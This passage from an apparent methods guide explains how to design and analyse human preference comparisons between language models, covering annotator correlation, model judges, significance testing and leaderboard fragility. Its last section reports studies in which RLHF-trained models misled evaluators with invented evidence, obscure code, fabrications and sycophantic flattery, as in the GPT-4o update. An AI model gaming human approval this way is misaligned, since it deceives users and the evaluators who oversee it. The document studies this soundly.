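About 100 annotators judging 14 prompts each is the cheapest of these. In general, if recruiting and training an annotator costs as much as c judgements, the best number of judgements per person is about √(c × (1 − ρ_annotator)/ρ_annotator). With c = 10 and a correlation ρ_annotator of 0.05, this is √190, or about 14. Doctors are hard to recruit, so each should judge more pairs than a crowdworker who needs little training.

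These numbers depend heavily on the correlation. At 0.10, which is close to what the GPT-5 comparisons in the story study implied, the minimum rises to 84 annotators, and 100 annotators would have to judge 44 prompts each. If the developer can't afford this, it can keep the 20 annotators and accept a less sensitive test. If each annotator makes 30 judgements, spread across the original 200 prompts, the test has 90% power only for a net preference of about 0.19 or more.

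Lee's appendix describes an extreme version of the same problem, in which every judgement is correlated with every other. A margin of 0.05 needs 1,051 judgements if they are independent, but no number is enough if they have a correlation of only 0.001.

### More prompts or more judgements per prompt

Under the variance formula, using each prompt once gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of judgements. Suppose 100 annotators make 1,400 judgements, and the prompt correlation is 0.10 as before.

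| Judgements per prompt | Prompts | Standard error | Power for a net preference of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.031 | 91% |
| 3 | about 467 | 0.032 | 87% |
| 10 | 140 | 0.038 | 75% |

A judgement on a new prompt adds more information than a second judgement on the same prompt, which partly repeats the first. If the developer kept its original 200 prompts, the 100 annotators would each have to make about 42 judgements to reach 90% power, which triples the work. Extra prompts are usually easy to get, since a product's logs contain plenty and the models write the responses.

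The prompts do have to be independent, though. Fifty prompts from one user, or about one document, are likely to favour the same model, so they provide less information than 50 unrelated prompts. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated benchmark scores for groups of related questions. Ignoring the groups made the standard error of a model's score too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the size of the groups and how similar their questions were.

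Earlier studies of text evaluation agree with the formula. *GENIE* (2021) compared labelling each example once with labelling a third as many examples three times, and favoured the single labels. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

More recent work appears to give the opposite advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. According to the version published in 2026, even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 judgements in total, and often far fewer, were enough for every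 dataset on at least one metric. These totals almost always included more than ten judgements per item.

The two sets of results mostly concern different goals. Pandita and colleagues found that many judgements per item helped most with metrics that are sensitive to the whole distribution of answers. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, which summarises their work, gives the example of people labelling comments as toxic or not. Two comments can have the same majority label even though people are much more divided about one of them, and only repeated judgements reveal this. Net preference is a plain average, so calculating it doesn't require knowing how divided people are about each pair. A developer that wants a reliable verdict on individual prompts, or to predict which answers will divide its users, should collect many more judgements per prompt.

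The developer also needs to repeat some prompts to measure agreement, estimate the prompt correlation and check for halo effects. With 1,400 judgements, it could use 1,100 prompts once and 100 randomly chosen prompts three times each, which leaves the power at about 90%.

### Adding a model judge

Model judges cost little per comparison, so a study can use one for most pairs and people for only a few. Averaging the model's answers is risky, however, because collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a systematic bias, such as favouring long responses. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues described in 2023, uses the smaller human sample to correct for this bias.

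Suppose a model judges 5,000 pairs and picks B in 62% of them, and people judge a random 500 of the same pairs. On those 500, the model picks B 63% of the time and people pick it 56% of the time, so the model seems to overstate B's share by seven percentage points. Subtracting this from 62% gives a corrected share of 55%.

A more flexible version lets the developer choose how much to rely on the model:

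estimate = human share + λ × (model's share on all pairs − model's share on the pairs that people judged)

Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out and gives 56%. The model is useful here because it chose B slightly more often on the human sample than on the full set. The sample therefore probably contained a few too many pairs that suited B, which would have raised B's share of the human choices too. The better the model predicts human choices from pair to pair, the larger λ should be. With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 55.6%.

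*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses the same idea under an older name, control variates. It shows that with the best λ and plenty of model judgements, the share of human judgements saved equals the squared correlation between the model's judgements and people's. On Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4 saved 12.2% of human judgements on average. Using a much smaller model saved 8.3%, which rose to 24.8% after the researchers trained it on votes about other language models. The largest saving on MT-Bench was 12.6%.

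At these rates, a test that needs 840 independent human judgements would need about 740 human judgements with GPT-4 or 630 with the specially trained judge. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the saving from a small human sample, but as with other small pilots, the estimate is imprecise. If 50 judgements show a correlation of 0.35, the true saving could plausibly be from about 1% to 33%.

More recent judges don't seem to save many more human judgements. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in a set of Arena votes. If the two models win equally often and the judge's mistakes favour neither, the correlation between the judge's and the humans' preferences is 2 × 0.6834 − 1 = 0.37, which saves about 13% of the human judgements. Saving half would require about 85% agreement.

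Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show a case where adding an LLM judge did not appear to reduce the number of human votes needed. They took three pairs of models from Arena and treated only 10% of the human votes as available, or 41 to 49 per pair, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judging the rest. For some pairs, the 90% confidence intervals from the judge alone never contained the win rate from the full set of human votes. The best corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, but were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. By the standard formula, the same human votes without a judge would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

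With so few human votes, the error in estimating the correction probably outweighed the gain. The judges' quality also varied between model pairs. Based on the reported error rates, GPT-5.2 could have saved about 22% on Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro with a large enough sample, but either judge would have saved only about 2% on Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that worked well in one comparison will work well in the next.

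Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that no unbiased correction of this kind can save more than half the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In a preference test, this means that the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model wins. That condition rarely holds for two closely matched models, because even a mediocre judge agrees with people more than 56% of the time. But their other limit, which depends on the correlation, applies to any pair.

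High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will save human work either. Suppose people pick B on 90% of pairs, and a judge picks B on 90% of pairs at random. They will agree 82% of the time and the judge will have no overall bias, but it will save no human work because its answers don't help predict whether people will pick B on a given pair. Dorner and colleagues also point out that the simple correction, with λ = 1, can be worse than ignoring the judge. For evenly matched models and a judge that agrees with people 68% of the time, a test with this correction would need about 28% more human judgements than a test without a judge.

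In the worked example, even a perfect judge would help very little. A judge sees only the prompt and the responses, so at best it can predict how people in general would judge each pair, but not the part of a judgement that depends on who is judging or on chance. The squared correlation therefore can't exceed the prompt correlation, which was 0.10, and the judge can save at most 10% of the independent human judgements. It also can't lower the minimum of 42 annotators, because using it to judge more pairs doesn't show whether the people in the human sample are typical.

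## Testing whether the observed preference could be chance

If people had no preference between the two models on average, B could still have got its lead of 60 overall judgements in the worked example by chance. A significance test estimates how often a lead at least that large would happen in that case.

### What a p-value means

The null hypothesis is that the average net preference is zero across all the people and prompts the developer could have drawn. Individual annotators may still have strong preferences, as long as they balance out. The p-value is the chance that either model would lead by at least the observed margin if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05.

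The chance that two models are equal depends partly on how often developers test equal models, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that this chance is 3%. Suppose a developer runs 100 trials like the worked example. The models are equal in 80 of them, and B has a true net preference of 0.10 in the other 20. About four of the 80 will give a false alarm. Each of the 20 has about a 39% chance of reaching significance, so about eight will. About a third of the significant results are then false alarms.

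A p-value doesn't measure the size of a preference. With a million independent judgements, a net preference of 0.005 would be highly statistically significant, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. A confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of net preferences that fit the data.

### Treating every judgement as independent

The sign test leaves out the ties and computes the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as this one. In 480 tosses, a fair coin gives 240 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √480/2 = 10.95. B's 270 wins are 30 above that average, so z = 30/10.95 = 2.74 and p is about 0.006.

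The developer can also keep the ties and test whether the average of the earlier scores (1 for B, 0 for a tie and −1 for A) differs from zero. This average is the net preference, 0.10. The scores have a variance of 0.79, so the standard error is √(0.79/600) = 0.036 and z = 2.76, almost the same as in the sign test.

Both calculations assume that the judgements are independent, but 20 people made all 600. With the design effect of 2.65, the standard error rises to 0.059, z falls to 1.69 and p rises to about 0.09. The 95% interval for net preference runs from −0.02 to 0.22, so the data are consistent with anything from a very slight preference for A to a substantial preference for B.

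If 100 annotators had each judged six pairs and produced the same totals, the design effect would be 1.45 and p would be about 0.02. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell which result applies.

### Averaging by annotator first

The simplest way to allow for shared annotators is to reduce each person's 30 judgements to one number. An annotator who picks B 15 times, picks A nine times and calls six ties has a net preference of (15 − 9)/30 = 0.20. With the correlations assumed so far, the 20 annotators' net preferences would have a standard deviation of about 0.254. The standard error of their average would then be 0.254/√20 = 0.057, and an average of 0.10 is 1.76 times that.

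The developer should compare this ratio with a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of annotators. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from only 20 numbers. The comparison gives a p-value of about 0.09.

Averaging by prompt would give 200 numbers, a standard error of 0.040 and a p-value of about 0.01. This understates the uncertainty because each annotator contributed to 30 of the averages, so the averages are not independent.

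*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, points out that a separate estimate may not exist for every group. For example, an annotator who always picks B has infinite log-odds, and one who calls every pair a tie has no win rate. Net preference avoids both problems. However, a simple average across annotators gives someone who judged three pairs as much influence as someone who judged 60.

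### Cluster-robust standard errors

A cluster-robust standard error allows for shared annotators without averaging their judgements first. In the trial, the developer would:

1. subtract the average, 0.10, from every score
2. add up what remains for each annotator
3. square the 20 sums and add the squares
4. multiply by 20/19, divide by 600² and take the square root.

An annotator's remainders mostly cancel out if the judgements are unrelated, but they add up to a large number if the annotator consistently favours one model, and squaring makes that number larger still. When everyone judges the same number of pairs, this method gives exactly the same standard error as averaging by annotator, 0.057. It is more useful when workloads differ or when the analysis also adjusts for side and length.

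To allow for shared prompts too, the developer calculates the variance three times: with judgements grouped by annotator, with judgements grouped by prompt, and with every judgement treated as independent. The developer then adds the first two variances and subtracts the third, which would otherwise be counted twice. As multiples of the independent variance, this gives 2.45 + 1.20 − 1 = 2.65, the same design effect as before. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the theory is less settled for grouping in two ways than for grouping in one.

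The factor of 20/19 is the simplest correction for having few annotators. The CR2 method instead adjusts the remainders, because each annotator has pulled the average towards their own scores. The jackknife leaves out one annotator at a time and measures how far the result moves. All three give the same answer for a plain average with equal workloads, but they can differ a lot otherwise. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations in which the jackknife was usually the most reliable, though it sometimes overstated the uncertainty. According to *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), few researchers had compared the jackknife with the standard method because the jackknife used to be hard to compute.

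The number of annotators alone doesn't show whether these corrections matter. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, recommend calculating them every time. MacKinnon and colleagues say that 20 groups can be enough in very favourable cases and 200 too few in bad ones. In a simulation they describe, one of 201 groups supplied half the data, and a test that should have given false alarms 5% of the time gave them almost 50% of the time. A preference test has the same problem if one annotator makes half the judgments. Comparing two experts with 18 crowdworkers is also risky, because the standard error can be far too low when one side has very few annotators.

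### Resampling annotators and prompts

The bootstrap simulates repeating the trial. The developer draws 20 annotators at random with replacement from the original 20, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the net preference from their judgements. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives a standard error. The same procedure works for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a model's rank.

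A bootstrap interval covers only variation in what the developer resampled. Fan and colleagues had 4,270 human comparisons of slides based on 993 figures, and resampled the figures. Their intervals therefore show how the ranking might change with other figures, but not with other people judging.

It's better to resample annotators and prompts separately, then combine the two variances with the earlier formula. Drawing both at the same time, so that a judgement counts six times if its annotator comes up twice and its prompt three times, would be much too cautious in the trial. It adds the independent variance where the earlier formula subtracts it, so the multiple is 2.45 + 1.20 + 1 = 4.65 and the standard error is 0.078.

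The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are few annotators or their workloads are very unequal. MacKinnon and colleagues relay the advice to look at the distribution of the resampled results. If it has two peaks, one or two annotators probably differ greatly from the rest.

### Flipping the signs

If neither model has an advantage, an annotator who favoured B by six judgements was equally likely to favour A by six. The developer can therefore reverse each annotator's lead for B with a probability of one half, add up the leads, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the total is at least 60 in either direction. The developer has to reverse all of an annotator's judgements together, because reversing them one by one would again treat them as independent.

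The result of this test depends on how divided the annotators are. In the earlier example, 13 annotators each picked B 17 times out of 24, and the other seven each picked A 17 times. Each annotator therefore favours one model by 10 judgements, and B leads by 60 in total. A flipped total is at least that large whenever 13 or more of the 20 leads point the same way, which happens 26% of the time. The trial's 270 wins to 210 would therefore be weak evidence that people in general prefer B.

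Very small panels can also provide only weak evidence against chance in this test. Five annotators have 32 possible patterns of signs, two of which are unanimous, so even if all five prefer B, p is 2/32, or about 0.06. If six annotators all agree, p is about 0.03.

Econometricians use a related method for regressions, called the wild cluster bootstrap. It fits the regression with B's advantage set to zero, then creates new datasets by randomly reversing the sign of each group's residuals. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend almost always using some version of it. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) tests another correction, whose results generally agreed with the wild cluster bootstrap but could differ substantially from those of standard methods when there were few groups.

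Sign-flipping assumes that a lead of any given size is equally likely to favor A or B. This assumption fails if most people slightly prefer B and a few strongly prefer A, even if the average preference is zero. The simple version also doesn't account for prompts shared between judgments.

### Using a mixed model

A mixed model, with random effects for annotators and prompts, can estimate B's advantage while adjusting for side and length. But it can fail without an obvious warning. Mandujano Reyes fitted one to simulated benchmark scores with weak correlations within groups, and the software estimated the group variance as zero, so the model treated related scores as independent. A developer should check the estimated variances before reading the p-value, and compare the result with the simpler average by annotator.

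The methods give these results for the overall question:

| Analysis | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|
| Every judgement independent | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Averages by prompt | 0.040 | 0.01 |
| Averages by annotator, t distribution | 0.057 | 0.09 |
| Annotators and prompts, normal distribution | 0.059 | 0.09 |
| Annotators and prompts, t distribution | 0.059 | 0.11 |
| Bootstrap of annotators and prompts together | 0.078 | 0.20 |

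The developer should choose the method before seeing the results. In this trial, allowing for differences between annotators matters much more than which suitable method the developer chooses.

### A study of readers' preferences

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared passages by language models with passages by human writers from leading creative writing programmes. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of a well-known author. In one condition, which covered 50 authors, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers. In the other, they first trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

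The readers were 28 people with creative writing training and 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific. They made 10,920 forced choices about style and writing quality, with the sides randomised. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and used CR2 standard errors clustered by reader.

| AI passages | Readers | Question | Odds ratio (95% interval) | AI's share of choices |
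|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Trained | Style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% |
| Instructions only | Trained | Quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% |
| Instructions only | General | Style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% |
| Instructions only | General | Quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% |
| Further training | Trained | Style | 8.16 (4.69–14.20) | 74% |
| Further training | Trained | Quality | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% |
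| Further training | General | Style | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |
| Further training | General | Quality | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |

The odds ratios look larger than the shares would suggest because the regression data include each choice twice, once for each passage, which roughly squares the odds. Trained readers picked the AI's style 74% of the time, which is odds of 2.86 to 1, and 2.86² is about 8.2. An odds ratio of 8 therefore doesn't mean that readers chose the AI eight times as often.

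Grouping judgements by reader substantially increased some standard errors. For trained readers judging quality in the first condition, treating the judgements as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.21 on the log-odds scale. The reported figure is 0.38, so the variance was about three times as large. The preference for human writing was strong enough to remain highly significant.

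The standard errors don't account for several readers judging the same pair. This matters most for trained readers' judgements of quality after the AI's further training, where the reported p was 0.010. Three trained readers judged each pair, and their agreement was 0.67 on a version of kappa for more than two people. Using that figure as the correlation between judgements of the same pair multiplies the variance by about 1 + 2 × 0.67 = 2.34, which raises p to about 0.09. These 28 readers may well have preferred the AI's passages in the study, but it is less certain that similar readers would prefer its passages in general. The other significant results remain significant after this adjustment.

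Averaging by author gives a similar check with both groups of readers combined. After further training, the AI's share of the quality choices ranged from 49% to 93% across the 30 authors. The average was 68%, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the overall preference for the AI doesn't depend on a few authors.

### Testing several aspects

The developer in the worked example asked three questions, so it had three chances of a false positive. If the models were equal and the tests independent, at least one test would be significant at the 5% level about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, tested all six pairs, and found at least one false difference 19% of the time.

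The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which brought that rate down to 4%. Holm's correction gives the same protection and is never less likely to detect a real difference. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, the developer compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The method remains valid when the tests are related, as they are when the same annotators answer every question.

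| Question | Net preference | Standard error | p | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | +0.20 | 0.058 | 0.0006 | 0.0167 | Yes, for B |
| Accuracy | −0.10 | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.025 | Yes, for A |
| Overall | +0.10 | 0.059 | 0.09 | 0.05 | No |

The leads on accuracy and overall are equally large, but only the accuracy lead is significant. Annotators called ties in 60% of accuracy judgements, so the scores vary less and the standard error is smaller. The table assumes that all three questions have the same design effect, which would need checking in a real trial. The accuracy result is also borderline, because the t distribution gives a p-value of about 0.026, just above the threshold of 0.025.

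The developer has to choose in advance which tests to correct together. If its decision depends only on the overall question, it can test that question at 0.05 without correction and treat the results for the named aspects as supporting information. Chakrabarty and colleagues applied Holm's correction across the two groups of readers, separately for each question and condition. Applying it to all eight comparisons at once wouldn't change which ones are significant.

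The correction matters more when there are many models. Mandujano Reyes compared six models' benchmark scores, which gave 15 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

### Showing that two models are about equally good

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two models are equal. The overall result in the trial isn't significant, but the interval reaches 0.22, a difference most developers would care about.

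Equivalence testing requires evidence that any difference between the models is small. The developer first chooses a margin, such as a net preference of 0.10, below which the difference wouldn't matter. The developer then tests whether the true value is above −0.10 and whether it is below 0.10, each at the 5% level. Both tests must succeed, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

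In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.197. The first test succeeds easily but the second fails, so the trial shows neither that the models differ nor that they are equivalent. If the models really were equal, a larger trial with 100 annotators judging 14 different prompts each would have about an 89% chance of showing equivalence.

Sometimes the developer needs only the first of the two tests. If B is cheaper to run, it may be enough to show that people don't like it much less than A. B's net preference is 0.20 above the limit of −0.10, or 3.4 standard errors, so the trial shows this for the overall question, but not for accuracy, where B's net preference is exactly at the limit.

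Chakrabarty and colleagues describe general readers as being "at parity" on style in the first condition, where p was 0.50. The confidence interval, not the p-value, justifies that description, because when converted into shares it runs from about 49% to 53%, which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. But this result is an average across models, and the models differed. General readers chose Claude's style 54.1% of the time and Gemini's 45.5%, and neither interval included 50%.

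### Looking at the results early

If the developer runs the test after every four annotators, up to five times, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, the test will falsely find a preference between two equally preferred models about 14% of the time. Recruiting more annotators because p came out at 0.09 also means testing twice, which raises the false alarm rate to about 8%.

Group sequential methods allow a fixed number of looks by using stricter thresholds. Two standard sets for five looks are:

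| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's, which make it very difficult but leave the final test almost as sensitive as if there had been no earlier looks. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds probably suit a preference test better, because an early result from four annotators is unreliable. Each look should come after a group of annotators has finished all its work.

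Other methods let the developer check the results as often as it likes. In one, the developer places imaginary bets on the judgements. It starts with £1, split equally between a pot for betting on B and a pot for betting on A, and bets 10% of each pot on every decisive judgement. The B pot grows by 10% when B wins and shrinks by 10% when A wins, and the A pot does the opposite. If every decisive judgement were a fair coin toss, the chance of the two pots' total ever reaching £20 would be at most 5%, so the developer can stop and declare a difference if the total reaches £20.

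After 270 wins for B and 210 for A, the total would be about £18. The ordinary sign test gave p = 0.006 for the same judgements, so being able to stop at any time makes the betting test less sensitive. This version also assumes independent judgements. If annotators each make several judgements, the developer can allow for this by placing one bet per annotator, with a gain or loss proportional to that person's net preference.

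*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) advises researchers to fix the stopping rule and the correction for multiple tests in advance. Stopping early because the budget has run out is harmless if nobody has looked at the results.

### How much depends on a few judgements

Removing a few votes can change the top of a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two language models' Bradley–Terry scores. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the order changed. Refitting rules out false reversals, but the method can still miss some small sets of votes that would change the order.

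| Data | Votes removed to change first place | All votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

All of these are human votes. The nine votes out of 49,938 mentioned earlier were judgements by a language model.

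In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, which ranked second, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry model gives a strong competitor a very high chance of beating a much weaker one, so losing to a weak model lowers its score much more than losing to an equal. Removing the two losses put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. This doesn't justify deleting them, because every model has some unexpected losses, and removing only one model's would favour it.

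The top two models were almost level, so a leaderboard that ranked them joint first would have been more accurate. Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, but Huang and colleagues found cases where a model was alone in first place on that measure and lost that position after they removed a small share of votes.

They suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it used expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. It also included only six models, so the top two may have been further apart.

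In the worked example, the developer would have to remove 61 of B's wins, about 10% of all judgements, to put A ahead. Removing whole annotators is more useful, since judgements from the same person tend to be correlated. If one person picked B 20 times and A four times, leaving them out would reduce the net preference from 0.10 to 44/570, or about 0.08. If leaving out a single annotator gave A the lead, the developer would need more annotators before replacing a working model.

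## When people prefer the worse answer

A significance test can show that B's lead over A is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that B's answers are better. Suppose the developer repeated the trial with thousands of annotators and found a net preference of 0.10, give or take 0.01. That would establish which model people choose. But if they choose B because they don't notice its mistakes, the larger trial is no better a guide to accuracy than the small one, because adding annotators averages out individual quirks but doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

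High agreement among annotators doesn't rule out a preference for the worse answer, because people who all miss the same error can still agree perfectly. To find out whether people prefer the better answer, the developer needs evidence other than their votes.

### Errors that annotators don't notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for errors in responses from five language models of the time. The models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do everyday tasks. Hidden instructions made some responses confident and others cautious. The crowdworkers' guidelines told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors at very different rates:

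| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary responses and a tenth of the errors in confident ones. The researchers' rates are rough, because they checked at most about 60 responses in each style and say their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. They also combined several crowdworkers' answers by taking the most common one, so an error that only one person in four noticed didn't count. A developer looking for errors should have someone verify every error that anyone reports, rather than use majority votes.

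The crowdworkers don't seem to have been careless. In an earlier experiment in the same study, they rated a response to the wrong prompt below a genuine one more than 97% of the time. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. That leaves little time to look anything up while checking two responses for seven types of error.

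Confident responses also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. Factual errors had much less effect on overall scores than refusals did. Different people gave the scores and marked the errors, so the scorers may not have noticed the errors.

In the worked example, the expert's check of the accuracy ties suggested that annotators had missed errors in 120 judgements, all of them B's. If annotators were right whenever they named a winner on accuracy, they noticed B's errors in 150 of 270 judgements (56%) and A's errors in all 90. A developer who finds a gap like this should check whether B sounds more certain than A.

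### Training models for approval

If people miss some errors, a model trained on their preferences can gain approval by making its errors harder to notice instead of making fewer of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training OpenAI used for InstructGPT.) One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the code and write their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

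| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Predicted judgements of correctness | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely raised the share of correct outputs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of all the tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's failed the student's first test.

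In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this result and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers was not given the passages. Under those conditions, the model being trained could learn only how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did this for only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

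The criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary training produces such misleading models, but people still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers from one such model.

More recent work shows that training on preferences can change a model's manner as well as its popularity. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a small Llama model on preferences from 1,500 people, then invited 530 of them back two years later to compare models blind. The participants preferred the trained versions to the original, though these were also wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers worry about the long-term effects of these traits, which a 52-minute session can't measure.

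Other studies have found more falsehood after training. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric and unverified claims became more common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models trained specifically to persuade produced more obvious fabrications as training went on and became worse at recognising fabrications.

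A developer can look for this by testing every new version on the same set of questions with known answers, which must be kept out of the training data. If people increasingly prefer the new versions while scores on those questions stay flat, the improvement is probably in style or persuasiveness.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

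OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. In an A/B test, the company gave a small number of users the new version and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it, and most automated evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers at the company felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

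The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. OpenAI thinks this helped weaken another training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company was therefore training and testing the model partly on the same kind of reaction, and a test like that can't show that the reaction is misleading.

Experiments have since measured how much people like being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 people either imagined themselves in a dispute or discussed a real one from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a response that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got an endorsement rated the response 9–15% higher in quality. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. When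 they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproval.

The experiment had no neutral response, so it can't show whether flattery attracted people or criticism put them off. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps separate these explanations by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an unmodified one, one instructed to be more flattering, one instructed to be less flattering, and an "objective" one meant to put accuracy first while staying respectful. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the unmodified one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%.

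In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. They gave the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified one, and rated it less respectful. The two flattering versions did no better than the unmodified one. Participants never saw the questions from the accuracy test, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. They may also have disliked the objective version's tone when it disagreed more than the disagreement itself, because the instructions affected tone as well as content.

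Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants considered a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic. The 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 areas, such as investing money or forecasting share prices, and most consulted a chatbot for some of these decisions. Even the unmodified chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

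These results are consistent if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found this pattern using responses that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. People preferred neutral or mildly affirming responses to critical ones, but liked responses less once the praise became excessive. In a preference test, people will therefore probably mark down excessive flattery, but they may prefer a response that is slightly too agreeable to one that rightly objects.

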